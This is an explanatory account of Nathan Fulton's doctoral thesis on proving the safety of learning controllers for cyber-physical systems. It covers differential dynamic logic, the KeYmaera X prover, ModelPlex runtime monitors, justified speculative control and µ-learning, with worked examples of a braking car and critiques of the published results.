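# Nathan Fulton's doctoral thesis "Verifiably Safe Autonomy for Cyber-Physical Systems"

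## The question of the thesis and the proof tools behind it, 2015–2017

*Verifiably Safe Autonomy for Cyber-Physical Systems* is Nathan Fulton's doctoral thesis, written at Carnegie Mellon University under André Platzer. In a cyber-physical system, such as a car or a drone, software controls motion or another physical process. For some of these systems, engineers can describe the physics with equations and prove, with a computer checking every step, that the control software never causes a collision. Such proofs are harder for software that learns by trial and error, because nobody has specified in advance what it will do. The thesis asks how a safety proof can still apply to a controller that learns.

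The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Nathan Fulton* entry and the *Curriculum Vitae* of Stefan Mitsch, who worked on the same proof tools, both date the thesis to 2018. Fulton's related papers present its argument, most compactly in *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), an invited paper he wrote with Platzer. *Safe AI for CPS* divides the planning and control software of a self-driving car into four layers. The lowest, low-level control, sets the brakes and the engine. Above it, local motion planning works out a single manoeuvre, such as a left turn. The third layer decides which kind of situation the car is in, such as an intersection or a lane change, and switches to the matching behaviour. The top layer plans the route.

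They claim that someone who starts from the right logic can prove the bottom layer safe and then extend the result upwards. For motion planning, they let a learning algorithm choose among actions already proved safe, a method they named justified speculative control. To choose between behaviours, they keep several proved models and discard those that observation contradicts, a method they named µ-learning. They can also add models through transformations that change a model and its proof together. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) refers readers to chapters 8 and 9 of the thesis for details of these model updates. The argument does not cover perception, and in 2018 the two regarded even the formal specification of a correct perception algorithm as an open problem. The US defence research agency DARPA and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit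 concerned with risks from powerful technologies, funded the work reported in the invited paper.

### Why testing falls short

Fulton and Platzer call it "completely infeasible" to establish the statistical safety of self-driving cars by testing, and cite a RAND Corporation report on how many miles that would take. For 95% confidence that fatal failures occur less than once in 100 million miles, a manufacturer's cars must drive about 300 million miles without one. A substantial change to the software restarts the count, and a controller that keeps learning changes its own behaviour as it drives.

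Fulton and Platzer also consider a disturbance, such as a gust or a slick patch, that occurs only 5% of the time. A probabilistic analysis might give it little weight, but the car will almost certainly meet it over a long drive. They therefore want to analyze everything that can happen, however unlikely, unless a probabilistic answer is good enough for the purpose. One proof can do this because it covers every starting position, speed and timing that the model permits, which is an infinite number of cases. They would still use testing, but verification removes whole classes of error at design time and leaves less for the tests to find.

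### Hybrid programs and the logic for reasoning about them

A proof about a braking car needs a language that can describe both the software, which runs in separate steps, and the car's motion, which is continuous. Hybrid programs describe both with only a handful of constructs. In the table, α and β stand for hybrid programs, e for an arithmetic expression, and Q for a condition that is either true or false.

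| Construct | What happens when it runs |
|---|---|
| x := e | x takes the value of e at once |
| x := * | x takes some arbitrary real value |
| ?Q | the run goes on if Q is true; otherwise the run does not count |
| α ; β | α runs, then β |
| α ∪ β | either α or β runs |
| α* | α runs any number of times, possibly zero |
| {x′ = f(x) & Q} | x follows the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |

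A test leaves the system's state unchanged and discards any run that fails it. So the program "?(the gap is large); a := A" allows acceleration only where the gap is large. The system may follow a differential equation for any length of time, including zero, but it must stay within the region Q while it does. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrates this with a bouncing ball. The ball moves under gravity within the region "height at least zero", so it cannot fall through the floor, and a discrete step reverses its velocity when it reaches the floor.

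Several constructs leave open which branch runs, how many times a loop repeats, or how long the motion lasts. Some choices are left open because nobody knows exactly what will happen, such as what the driver in front will do. Others are left open deliberately. A real cruise controller takes into account gear, engine speed and passenger comfort, but a model that just permits "accelerate or brake" is far easier to prove things about. This is convenient in ordinary verification, and Fulton's thesis relies heavily on it because a learning algorithm can make the choices that the model leaves open.

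Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is the logic in which one states and proves what holds after the runs of a hybrid program. It adds two operators to ordinary logic and real arithmetic. The formula [α]P means that P is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one. Safety claims nearly always take this shape:

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

Here ctrl is the control software, plant is the physics, and the star repeats them in a loop. The formula means that if the condition init holds at the start, safe holds after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and the physics responds. This covers every moment of a drive, because the motion may stop at any instant and the loop after any round, so each moment is the end of some run.

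The proof rules break a program into parts. Proving that P holds after every run of α ∪ β means proving it for α and for β separately. For α; β, it means proving that every run of α ends in a state from which every run of β leads to P. A test becomes an assumption. These steps reduce a question about a whole machine to questions about its differential equations and about real arithmetic. Some procedures can always answer the arithmetic questions, although Platzer notes that the computation required can grow doubly exponentially with the complexity of the formula.

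### A car that must stop before an obstacle

The running example in Fulton and Platzer is a car at position p with speed v on a straight road, with a fixed obstacle ahead at position o. They also allow for disturbances, which this description omits. The controller can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and it can act again after at most T seconds. The claim to prove is that p < o at all times.

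Braking from speed v at rate B takes a distance of v²/2B. That suggests the condition on which the proof turns:

o − p > v²/2B

In words, the gap is larger than the braking distance. The controller may brake at any time. It may accelerate only if the gap would still exceed the braking distance after a full T seconds of acceleration:

o − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B

At 20 metres per second, with B = 5, A = 3 and T = 0.5, the braking distance is 40 metres, and the test for acceleration requires about 56.6 metres. Between those two distances, the model allows the car only to brake.

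A condition like this is a loop invariant, meaning that it is true before the loop starts and each round preserves it. The proof has to establish both of these facts and show that the invariant implies safety. The first is easy because init contains the condition, which is necessary because no controller can stop a car in time if it begins 10 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second. Safety is also easy to prove, because the braking distance is never negative. If the gap is larger than the braking distance, it is therefore larger than zero, and the car has not reached the obstacle.

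That leaves the single round, where the physics comes in. Call the difference between the gap and the braking distance the margin:

m = o − p − v²/2B

While the car moves with acceleration a, its position changes at rate v and its speed at rate a, so the margin changes at the rate

m′ = −v − va/B = −v(1 + a/B)

If the controller brakes, a = −B and the rate is zero. The car uses up road as fast as its braking distance shrinks, so a positive margin stays positive until the car stops. If the controller accelerates, a = A and the margin falls, since the model does not let the car roll backwards. The margin is then smallest at the end of the period, but the controller may accelerate only if the margin would still be positive after the full T seconds. Both branches preserve the invariant for one round, and therefore for any number of rounds, which proves the claim.

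This argument does not depend on when the controller brakes or why it accelerates. It proves safety both for a controller that brakes at every opportunity and for one that accelerates until the test no longer allows it.

The hard part for a human is thinking of the invariant. Fulton and Platzer point out that the general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every formula of this shape. People and heuristics have to supply the ideas, and a program then checks them.

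### A small core and proofs written as programs

That program is KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for dL that Fulton helped build. In *KeYmaera X* (2015), Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues presented it as a from-scratch rewrite of an older prover, KeYmaera. KeYmaera had been used successfully in case studies on the European Train Control System, aircraft collision avoidance and surgical robots. But it mixed trusted reasoning and proof search in one body of code, which made the prover hard to extend and its correctness hard to establish.

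The correctness of KeYmaera X depends only on a kernel of about 1,700 lines of code. The kernel holds 49 axioms, written almost as they appear in textbooks, and a few rules. The main rule is uniform substitution, which fills in the particular programs and formulas for each case. Only the kernel can create the internal object that certifies a formula as proved. Search strategies, the scheduler and the user interface can only read these certificates, so a mistake in a search strategy can waste time or make a proof attempt fail, but it cannot cause a false formula to be certified. The kernel excludes the code that reads and prints formulas, which is another 1,700 lines, and the solvers for differential equations, whose correctness KeYmaera had to assume.

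A core of that size is small enough for a person to read. The kernel has since grown slightly, to about 2,000 lines according to the project's page, *KeYmaera X*. The page also lists a 2017 paper in which Brandon Bohrer and colleagues checked the soundness theorem for the prover's calculus in two other provers, Isabelle/HOL and Coq. Users must still trust some software outside the kernel. Platzer acknowledges that the prover relies on external programs, Mathematica or Z3, for real arithmetic, and that methods for checking their answers work in practice only on problems of medium difficulty.

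Because the kernel is tiny, proofs written directly in its terms are impractically long. Users therefore write tactics, short programs that call the kernel many times. The 2015 system already had operators for running one tactic after another, trying one and falling back on a second, repeating a tactic until nothing changes, and treating each branch of the proof separately. In one case study, tactics automated the roughly 60% of steps that had needed manual work in the older prover. Users of KeYmaera X now script such proofs in Bellerophon, a language that Fulton, Mitsch, Bohrer and Platzer published in 2017.

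Fulton and Platzer print a three-command Bellerophon proof for a car model much like the one above. The first command moves the initial condition into the list of assumptions. The second applies the loop rule with an invariant, an inequality containing v²/2B, which is the only part of the argument a person has to supply. The third runs a general search tactic called master, which proves the remaining branches automatically.

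For someone writing a proof, this is mostly a convenience. It matters much more for the thesis, because software can edit a program. Suppose measurements show that a particular car's brakes deliver exactly 5 metres per second squared. A script can replace B with 5 throughout the model and the tactic, then rerun the tactic to prove the new model. More ambitious edits add a noise term to the equations or make the obstacle move, and adjust the controller and proof to match. The small kernel makes it reasonable to automate such edits, since nobody has to trust the script. The kernel will reject the result if the script breaks the tactic.

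*A Logic of Proofs for Differential Dynamic Logic*, which the bibliography *Nathan Fulton* dates to 2016, came between the prover and Bellerophon and also treats proofs as objects. A logic of proofs has expressions for proofs as well as the usual ones for numbers and formulas. The paper's subtitle gives its purpose as independently checkable proof certificates, which are records of finished proofs that other software could check. A tactic is more like a set of instructions for producing a proof, so it is more useful to keep when the model is going to change.

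### What a learner brings, and what the proof leaves out

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial which action to take in each state to collect the most reward. The simplest version that Fulton and Platzer describe has finite sets of states and actions. An environment determines which state follows each action in a given state, and a reward function assigns a number to each such step. More generally, the environment determines only the probabilities of the next state. A policy maps states to actions, and the algorithm searches for the policy with the greatest cumulative reward over the long run. For the car, the reward might be progress along the road.

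In their slides for *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer describe proof and learning as having complementary weaknesses. A verified model establishes "what is safe" but not "what is useful". For example, a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the safety condition p < o but isn't useful. Learning finds effective behaviour but doesn't provide strong guarantees.

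The form of the dL formula suggests a way to join them, because it covers every run of the hybrid program, whatever choices the controller makes. A learned policy that picks only actions the program permits can therefore produce only runs that the proof already covers, regardless of how the policy came about or whether anyone understands it. But a learning algorithm given only the actions "accelerate" and "brake" can choose to accelerate when the program's test forbids it, so something has to enforce that test at every step while the car drives. KeYmaera X can derive such runtime checks from the proved model, using a method called ModelPlex.

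All of this concerns the model, so the theorem applies to the machine only as far as the equations describe it accurately. Platzer jokes that one could rename the bouncing-ball proof from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx and the prover would still accept it, though no car would be any safer.

At 20 metres per second and 45 metres from the obstacle, the car with B = 5 satisfies the invariant because its braking distance is 40 metres. On a wet road, where the brakes manage only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres and hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second. The proof is still valid, but it assumes stronger braking than the car has on that road. The version of the model with disturbances can allow for this. If the designer assumes that up to 1 metre per second squared of braking may be lost, the invariant requires a gap of more than 50 metres and the car stops in time. But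 this allowance is also an assumption about the road, and it will fail on ice.

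## Learning inside one proved model, 2018

Even when the equations describe the road accurately, the proof does not rank the actions it permits, so a learning algorithm can search for the best one by trial and error. Fulton and Platzer presented their method for this, justified speculative control (JSC), in 2018 at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. JSC works with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

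JSC depends on two checks that run while the car drives. The controller monitor tests whether the model permits a proposed action, and the model monitor tests whether the car has just moved as the equations predict.

### How ModelPlex derives the monitors

A useful monitor has to catch departures from the model while the loop invariant, "the gap is larger than the braking distance", still holds. Testing the safety condition itself, p < o, is too late because the test fails only when the car has reached the obstacle. Testing the invariant is also too late, as Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex*, because a car that has already violated it has no proved way to stop in time.

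ModelPlex starts from the question of whether the model could have produced the latest measurements. Write x for the values before a control cycle and x⁺ for the values after it. The formula

⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ x = x⁺

means that at least one run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones. In principle this formula is already a perfect monitor. In practice a car's computer cannot evaluate it in time, because it contains a loop, open choices and differential equations.

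KeYmaera X therefore simplifies the formula before the car drives. It replaces the loop with a single round, since the monitor will run again in the next round. It replaces the differential equations with their solutions and eliminates the remaining unknowns. Unlike an ordinary proof, which continues until nothing is left to show, this one leaves some arithmetic that is true for some measurements and false for others. This arithmetic is the monitor. Every simplification is a proof step, so the prover also establishes that the original formula holds whenever the arithmetic does. Checking the arithmetic on concrete numbers takes little computation, and the amount grows only linearly with the length of the formula.

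For the stopping car without disturbances, the model monitor requires that after t seconds at a permitted acceleration a,

p⁺ = p + vt + at²/2, v⁺ = v + at, o⁺ = o

with t no longer than the control cycle T and the speed never negative. If the monitor has returned true in every cycle since a safe start, the car is safe now. This follows because each true result adds one more round of the model to an unbroken run, and the safety proof covers every such run.

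ModelPlex derives the controller monitor from the control program alone, without the differential equations. The monitor checks each command before it reaches the engine or the brakes. If the monitor returns true, the control program permits the action in the current state, and choosing it preserves the invariant. ModelPlex replaces any action that fails the check with a fail-safe action from the proved model.

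### The stopping car with a learner in control

Suppose the car again travels at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop, but can now accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and change its action once a second. If it accelerates for one cycle, it covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs another 22²/10 = 48.4 metres to stop, so accelerating is safe only if the gap is larger than 21 + 48.4 = 69.4 metres.

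When the car is 60 metres from the obstacle, the controller monitor accepts only braking. At 80 metres it accepts both braking and acceleration, and the learner picks the action with the higher expected reward. If the car accelerates, it is 59 metres from the obstacle a second later. Accelerating for another second would require 80.6 metres, so the monitor now accepts only braking. However strongly the reward favours progress along the road, the monitor rules out acceleration while the car still has room to stop.

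### The algorithm step by step

JSC wraps these checks around two functions, *choose* and *update*, which belong to the learning algorithm. It proceeds as follows:

1. Set both the previous and the current state to the initial state, and the last action to "do nothing". The model monitor accepts this combination because nothing has changed.
2. If the current state ends the trial, stop.
3. Use the model monitor to check whether the last action, taken in the previous state, explains the current state.
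4. If it does, collect the actions that pass the controller monitor and let *choose* pick one of them.
5. If it does not, let *choose* pick from all actions.
6. Carry out the action and observe the new state.
7. Pass the old state, the action and the new state to *update*, so that the learner can adjust its estimates, and go back to step 2.

The published listing mistakenly passes the initial "do nothing" action to the model monitor in every round, because no line updates the action. The formal definition after the listing uses the previous action, as the steps above do.

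### What the theorem guarantees

Fulton and Platzer call an environment accurately modelled if its response to any action the control program permits in a given state is a possible run of the plant. Their theorem assumes a proof of the formula init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe. If the environment is accurately modelled, every state the learner visits is safe, including those it visits in its earliest trials.

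The proof is by induction, using the loop invariant from the original safety proof. The initial state satisfies the invariant. Suppose the state at the start of some round does too. The environment has behaved as modelled so far, so the model monitor returns true and the learner can choose only an action that passes the controller monitor. That choice is a run of ctrl, and because the model is accurate, the motion that follows is a run of plant. The original safety proof shows that a run of ctrl followed by a run of plant preserves the invariant. The next state therefore satisfies the invariant, which implies safety.

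A further result covers the policy extracted after training, provided that it comes with a fallback policy already known to be safe. This condition is reasonable because the car may later encounter states that training never visited, where the learned policy has no basis for choosing an action.

The accuracy assumption is strong because it covers every state and every permitted action, so a model that is right 99% of the time does not satisfy it. The theorem also requires that at least one safe action always be available. If there is none, the learning process in the formal definition ends, which keeps the theorem true but would not stop a moving car. The stopping car meets this requirement because braking remains available as long as the invariant holds.

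Fulton and Platzer also assume that the learner observes the entire state directly. The induction works only if the model monitor returns true whenever the model is right, and a sensor error can break this condition. Suppose that the car brakes for a second from 20 metres per second and travels exactly the 17.5 metres that the model predicts, but a sensor reports 17.6. The equation for p⁺ is then false, so the model monitor returns false. In ModelPlex this false alarm only reduces efficiency, because a fail-safe action takes over. In JSC it lifts the restriction on the learner, so an oversensitive monitor makes the car less safe. The same can happen with perfect sensors if the simplification steps have made the monitor stricter than the model, which Fulton and Platzer acknowledge is possible.

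Engineers can build tolerances into the model to reduce such alarms. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) derive monitors that allow for bounded sensor error and for actuators that do not exactly follow the controller's commands. The JSC theorem does not include these refinements.

### The cruise control experiments

Fulton and Platzer tested JSC in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another and must not hit it. The state is the distance between the cars and their relative speed. The follower can open the gap at any time. It can close the gap only if a test like the one for the stopping car succeeds, and it can hold its relative speed only when that speed is zero. The learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-run reward for each action in each state. For comparison, Fulton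 and Platzer also trained ordinary Q-learning without monitors.

After training, they ran each learned policy from every initial state where a crash was avoidable. They counted how often the follower crashed, fell so far behind that it lost the leader, or followed steadily. They then repeated the experiment in an environment that violated the model by shifting the relative position of the cars by −2 units with 5% probability.

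| Environment | Training steps | JSC: crash | JSC: fall behind | JSC: steady | Q-learning: crash | Q-learning: fall behind | Q-learning: steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| As modelled | 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Disturbed | 1,000 | 3 | 12,539 | 306 | 10,950 | 1,745 | 153 |
| Disturbed | 100,000 | 5 | 12,359 | 484 | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

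JSC had no crashes in the modelled environment, as the theorem guarantees. It also followed the leader steadily from more initial states, 473 against 72 after 100,000 steps, and Fulton and Platzer conclude that the restriction makes learning more efficient. They write that JSC fell behind less often too, but their figures show the opposite. The fully trained JSC policy lost the leader from 96% of the 12,848 initial states, so the monitors mostly replaced crashes with overcautious driving.

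JSC would also face a harder test against a learner that had mastered the task. Ordinary Q-learning hardly improved between 1,000 and 100,000 steps and still crashed from more than four-fifths of the states. Fulton and Platzer describe the experiments as preliminary and leave more complex environments and stronger learning algorithms to future work.

The theorem no longer applies in the disturbed environment, yet JSC crashed from at most 7 initial states in any of the three training runs. The overcaution probably helped, since a car that has dropped well back can be shifted slightly without crashing.

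### When the model is wrong

The model monitor compares a prediction with what has already happened, so it cannot prevent the step that reveals the error. For example, the stopping car might again be 80 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, but on a wet road where it brakes at 4 metres per second squared instead of 5. The learner accelerates, which the controller monitor allows. A second later the car is 59 metres away at 22 metres per second, as predicted, so the model monitor returns true. It cannot detect the weak braking until the car brakes. When the car brakes for the next second, it slows to 18 metres per second instead of the predicted 17, and the monitor returns false for the first time. The car is now 39 metres from the obstacle and needs 40.5 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 3.5 metres per second. If it had started braking 80 metres away, it would have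 stopped after 50 metres.

Mitsch and Platzer explain why this problem is specific to physical systems. Software can cancel a bad command before it takes effect, but once the car has moved, "there is no way of reverting time". They prove that a fallback controller preserves the invariant if it intervenes at the start of the step that violates the model, but a monitor that compares measurements detects the violation only at the end of that step.

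ModelPlex partly addresses this with a prediction monitor, which Mitsch and Platzer derive for deviations from the model that have a known bound. Before the car acts, the monitor checks whether any disturbance within that bound could break the invariant before the next cycle. The car model with disturbances would also have helped. With an allowance of 1 metre per second squared, it requires a gap of 87.6 metres before the car can accelerate, so the car on the wet road would have braked at once. Both remedies need the bound in advance, and Mitsch and Platzer accept that no controller can guarantee safety against unbounded deviations.

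Once the model monitor fails, ModelPlex falls back on a fail-safe action, while JSC lets the learner do anything. Fulton and Platzer justify this freedom on the grounds that the list of safe actions came from a model that has just turned out to be wrong, so a listed action may cause a crash that a forbidden one would avoid. This is a good reason not to trust the list blindly, but it gives the learner no better guidance, and an inexperienced learner with a free choice may well do worse than a car that brakes.

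The guarantee also may not return when the model becomes accurate again. Suppose a shove leaves the car 39 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, one metre short of its braking distance. The model monitor fails, the learner happens to brake, and the car responds as modelled. The model monitor now returns true, so the restriction applies again. But the car is 21.5 metres from the obstacle at 15 metres per second and needs 22.5 metres to stop. The controller monitor that Fulton and Platzer print for this car requires a gap larger than the braking distance even for braking, so it rejects every action.

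Fulton and Platzer address the lack of guidance with an additional reward. They turn the model monitor from a yes-or-no test into a number that measures how far the observed state is from the prediction. While the monitor is failing, the learner gets more reward for making that number smaller, which should drive it back to states that the model describes. In the cruise control simulation, this reward reduced the number of initial states that led to a crash from 3 to 2 with a 5% perturbation, from 18 to 16 at 25%, and from 41 to 34 at 50%. Their slides give 24 instead of 34 for the last figure.

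The first two differences are too small to mean much, and Fulton and Platzer describe the method as a best-effort attempt, with no theorem to support it. It also may not work in general, because an action can match the model and still be unsafe. On the wet road, acceleration matches the model perfectly but braking does not, so a learner that optimized only for matching the model would accelerate towards the obstacle.

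### Comparison with temporal-logic shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), presented at the same conference, restricts a learner in a different way. The designer states the safety rules in temporal logic, which describes what must hold over a sequence of steps. One rule, for example, is that a valve, once switched, must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified, finite-state description of the environment that covers everything the real environment might do. An algorithm treats the rules and the abstraction as a game against the environment and computes the states from which the controller can always avoid breaking a rule. The shield permits only actions that lead to those states. For a 100-litre water tank, the game has 602 states, and the shield blocks opening the inflow valve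 when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because it might overflow before the valve can close again.

The algorithm computes the shield without a human-supplied invariant, and Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in the abstraction. Fulton and Platzer object that this logic cannot express differential equations. To shield the stopping car, someone would have to divide its positions and speeds into finitely many cells and show separately that the abstraction covers the car's real motion. A dL proof uses the equations directly. Both methods depend on the description of the environment. In the shield's game, the controller wins if an observation contradicts the abstraction, so the shield then permits every action, as JSC does when its model monitor fails.

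## Learning when several models might be right, 2018–2019

JSC and the temporal-logic shield each depend on a single description of the environment. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer proposed giving the learner several proved models, so that if one turned out to be wrong, the learner would still have to obey the others. They developed the idea in their 2019 paper on "off-model" learning, in which the designers do not know in advance which model is right.

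With a set of candidate models, the stopping car can start out cautious and act more freely as it rules models out. If the designer instead wrote one cautious model with a disturbance allowance, the car would have to keep the larger gap of 87.6 metres even on a dry road, no matter how often its brakes had worked perfectly.

### Changing a model and its proof together

Every candidate needs a safety proof, and writing each proof by hand would be slow. Fulton and Platzer generate candidates with verification-preserving model updates (VPMUs). A VPMU maps a dL formula φ and a Bellerophon tactic e that proves φ to a new formula ψ and a tactic f that proves ψ. They describe VPMUs as preserving the key safety properties, but the formal definition requires only that f prove ψ, so somebody still has to check that ψ rules out the right accidents.

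Many of the updates change a model's differential equations first and then derive a matching control program and proof. The equations come first because they are an assumption about the world, which data can correct, and because the control program follows from them and the safety condition.

The simplest update replaces B with a measured braking rate. An automatic version detects which variables are parameters and uses the initial conditions to restrict the values it may insert.

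Another update tightens a model's bounds. Models written for verification often replace a varying quantity with its worst case, which is safe but makes the controller overcautious. The update substitutes an approximation from a series expansion and adds a step to each branch of the proof to show that the approximation is a bound. For example, sin x is never more than 1, but for positive x it is also never more than x, which is a much tighter bound when x is small.

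An engineer can add a disturbance term to allow for imperfect sensors and actuators. The update inserts the term into the equations, recalculates the controller's tests and modifies the proof. This kind of change turns the original model of the stopping car into the cautious one.

Changing a model's static obstacle into a moving one is useful when a robot cannot tell what kind of object is ahead. The object might stand still, move in a straight line or oscillate, and each possibility can become a candidate model. In the published example the obstacle moves in a circle, so the controller must keep its distance from the whole circle instead of one point. The new proof first shows that the obstacle stays on the circle. Fulton and Platzer print the motion as x′ = −y, y′ = −x, but the second equation has a sign error, since circular motion needs y′ = x.

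The last update, Learn Linear Dynamics, needs no initial model, only data from earlier runs and a safety condition. It searches exhaustively for differential equations that fit the data, uses their solutions to compute a safe controller, and writes a tactic that proves the controller safe. It handles only equations whose solutions can be expressed in arithmetic that an algorithm can decide, which excludes some linear equations. A braking car qualifies because its position and speed are polynomials in time. Fulton and Platzer refer to chapter 9 of the thesis for the full mechanism. The proof assumes that the learned equations are right, but they may fit the next run less well than they fitted the earlier ones.

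Engineers can also chain updates. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer suggested applying every update to every available model, up to a fixed number of rounds. If four updates can follow one another in any order, sequences of up to three updates can turn one model into as many as 85. This takes a lot of computation, so they recommend doing most of it before the car drives.

### Acting safely under every remaining model

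ModelPlex derives a controller monitor and a model monitor for each candidate. A candidate is feasible as long as no observation has contradicted it. Model update learning, or µ-learning, adds the following steps to any reinforcement learning algorithm:

1. Start with the full set of candidates.
2. After each action, run every candidate's model monitor on the previous state, the action and the new state. Remove the candidates whose monitors return false.
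3. Collect the actions that pass the controller monitors of all remaining candidates.
4. Let the learning algorithm choose one of these actions, carry it out, and update its estimates from the new state and the reward.
5. Return to step 2 until the trial ends.

Suppose there are two candidate models of the stopping car. Full braking decelerates the car at 5 metres per second squared in the dry-road model and at 4 in the wet-road model. Both models have the same "full brakes" command and differ only in the equations for its effect.

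The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 75 metres from the obstacle. The dry-road model permits acceleration if the gap is larger than 69.4 metres, as before. In the wet-road model, the car needs 60.5 metres to stop after a second of acceleration, instead of 48.4, so the required gap is 81.5 metres. At 75 metres, only the dry-road model permits acceleration, so the learner has to brake.

If the road is dry, the car travels 17.5 metres in the next second and slows to 15 metres per second. The wet-road model predicted 18 metres and 16 metres per second, so its monitor returns false and µ-learning removes the model. The next time the car is travelling at 20 metres per second on this road, 75 metres from an obstacle, it may accelerate.

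On a wet road, the same second of braking rules out the dry-road model. Having both candidate models also prevents the wet-road crash that JSC allowed, because under the wet-road model the car may not accelerate when it is 80 metres from the obstacle.

Both models predict the same result when the car accelerates, so accelerating provides no information about its brakes. Both also permit it at 100 metres, so a learner rewarded for progress might keep accelerating without finding out what kind of road it is on. Fulton and Platzer therefore add an active version of µ-learning. Each model predicts the next state for a proposed action, so the algorithm can look for a safe action on which the remaining models' predictions differ, which in this case is braking. The elimination rate, a number between 0 and 1, determines how often the algorithm must choose such an action.

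### Safety and convergence

Fulton and Platzer call a candidate model accurate if it has a safety proof and its equations allow the environment's response to every action the model permits. They prove in Theorem 1 that if the initial set of candidates contains an accurate model, every state the learner visits is safe.

In the preprint, Fulton and Platzer prove this by an induction like the one for JSC, with an added step to show that the accurate model stays in the set. The set contains the accurate model at the start, and that model's monitor returns true after every round because the environment responds as the model's equations allow. Every action the learner takes has therefore passed the accurate model's controller monitor. The learner doesn't need to identify which candidate is accurate. Wrong candidates only rule out actions, so they can make the car slower but not less safe.

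The printed induction carries forward only the fact that the current state is safe, which is too weak because a car 1 metre from the obstacle at 20 metres per second also satisfies p < o. The argument works if the induction carries forward the accurate model's loop invariant instead. The car must also start in a state that satisfies the accurate model's initial condition, but the definitions omit this requirement. On the wet road at 20 metres per second, the car must start more than 50 metres from the obstacle.

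According to Theorem 2, µ-learning never removes the accurate model. The proof assumes that a monitor returns true whenever its model is right, but the paper's definition of a monitor guarantees only the converse, that the model fits whenever the monitor returns true. A small sensor error could therefore eliminate the accurate model. µ-learning has no step that restores a model, whereas JSC reapplies its restriction as soon as the monitor returns true.

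Theorem 3 concerns the active version. If in every state some action is safe for all models and would expose a particular wrong model, the probability that µ-learning has removed that model approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. With one wrong model and an elimination rate of 0.1, the chance that it remains after 50 rounds is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For several wrong models, the printed proof sums the probabilities of too few successful experiments but omits the binomial coefficients. The corrected sum also tends to zero. If the condition holds for every wrong model, the set shrinks to the accurate model alone with probability 1.

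Even the two-model car does not quite meet this condition. When the car is standing still, the dry-road and wet-road models predict the same outcome for every action, so no experiment can distinguish them until the car moves.

Fulton and Platzer show that removing a model whenever possible is not enough to reach the smallest set. In their counterexample, which they credit to section 8.4.4 of the thesis, x must never become negative. In each round, the learner first sets x to 0 or 1. Then x changes at a rate F while a clock t runs from zero.

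The three candidates set F to 0, 5 or x. The learner may always set x to 0, but it may set x to 1 only while the clock t reads zero. The clock never resets, so the learner gets one chance to use x := 1. After s seconds, the candidates predict these values of x:

| Action | F = 0 | F = 5 | F = x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x := 1, only at t = 0 | 1 | 1 + 5s | eˢ |
| x := 0 | 0 | 5s | 0 |

Suppose F = 0 is accurate and the learner starts with x := 0. This experiment is useful because it removes F = 5, but x := 0 is then the only action left, and it can never distinguish F = 0 from F = x. Starting with x := 1 would have removed both wrong models at once. An algorithm would have to plan its experiments ahead to avoid getting stuck this way.

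The leftover model doesn't restrict the learner any further here, because all three candidates permit the same actions. When candidates permit different actions, a wasted experiment could leave the learner permanently overcautious.

### Two simulated driving tasks

Fulton and Platzer tested µ-learning on adaptive cruise control, this time with an unknown factor p that multiplies the relative acceleration of the two cars. They drew p at random for each training episode and held it constant throughout. The disturbance update added p to the equations, and parameter instantiation produced candidate models with particular values of p. Over 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps each, µ-learning never crashed, whereas JSC crashed 204 times. µ-learning also collected substantially more reward.

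Theorem 1 predicts the absence of crashes when the set contains the right value of p. JSC had only one model, which lacked the correct p, so the comparison mainly measures the benefit of having the right model available. Fulton and Platzer do not report how many candidates they used or how quickly the set shrank, which would help readers judge whether the method scales.

In the other task, a car crosses an intersection with another car in it, then approaches a crosswalk. A pedestrian either continues along the sidewalk or steps into the crosswalk at some point along its width. Each subtask has its own models, and µ-learning restores the full set when one subtask ends, because a model that was wrong at the intersection may be right at the crosswalk. The guarantee carries over only if every state in which a subtask can end is a safe starting state for whichever subtask comes next. Fulton and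 Platzer present this task as a demonstration and give no crash or reward figures for it.

### Limits of the candidate set

The safety theorem fails if the accurate model is missing from the set. Suppose the brakes deliver 4.5 metres per second squared. After a second of braking from 20 metres per second, the car is travelling at 15.5, which contradicts both the dry-road and the wet-road model. This leaves the set empty, and the published algorithm permits every action because each is trivially safe for all models in an empty set. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer suggested falling back on an unverified model as a last resort. In *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), Platzer conceded that "magic is needed instead" if all the assumptions are completely wrong.

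Updates weaken the requirement, because the engineers only need to have applied some sequence of them that leads from an initial model to the accurate one. But braking rates vary continuously, and the set of models is finite. Fulton and Platzer suggest either using a grid of values or identifying the parameter with a separate procedure. With a grid, the true value will usually fall between two points. The disturbance update can make each candidate cover a range of values, but the controller must then be more cautious. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) described finite model families as a limited way to express uncertainty and replaced them with bounds that tighten at runtime.

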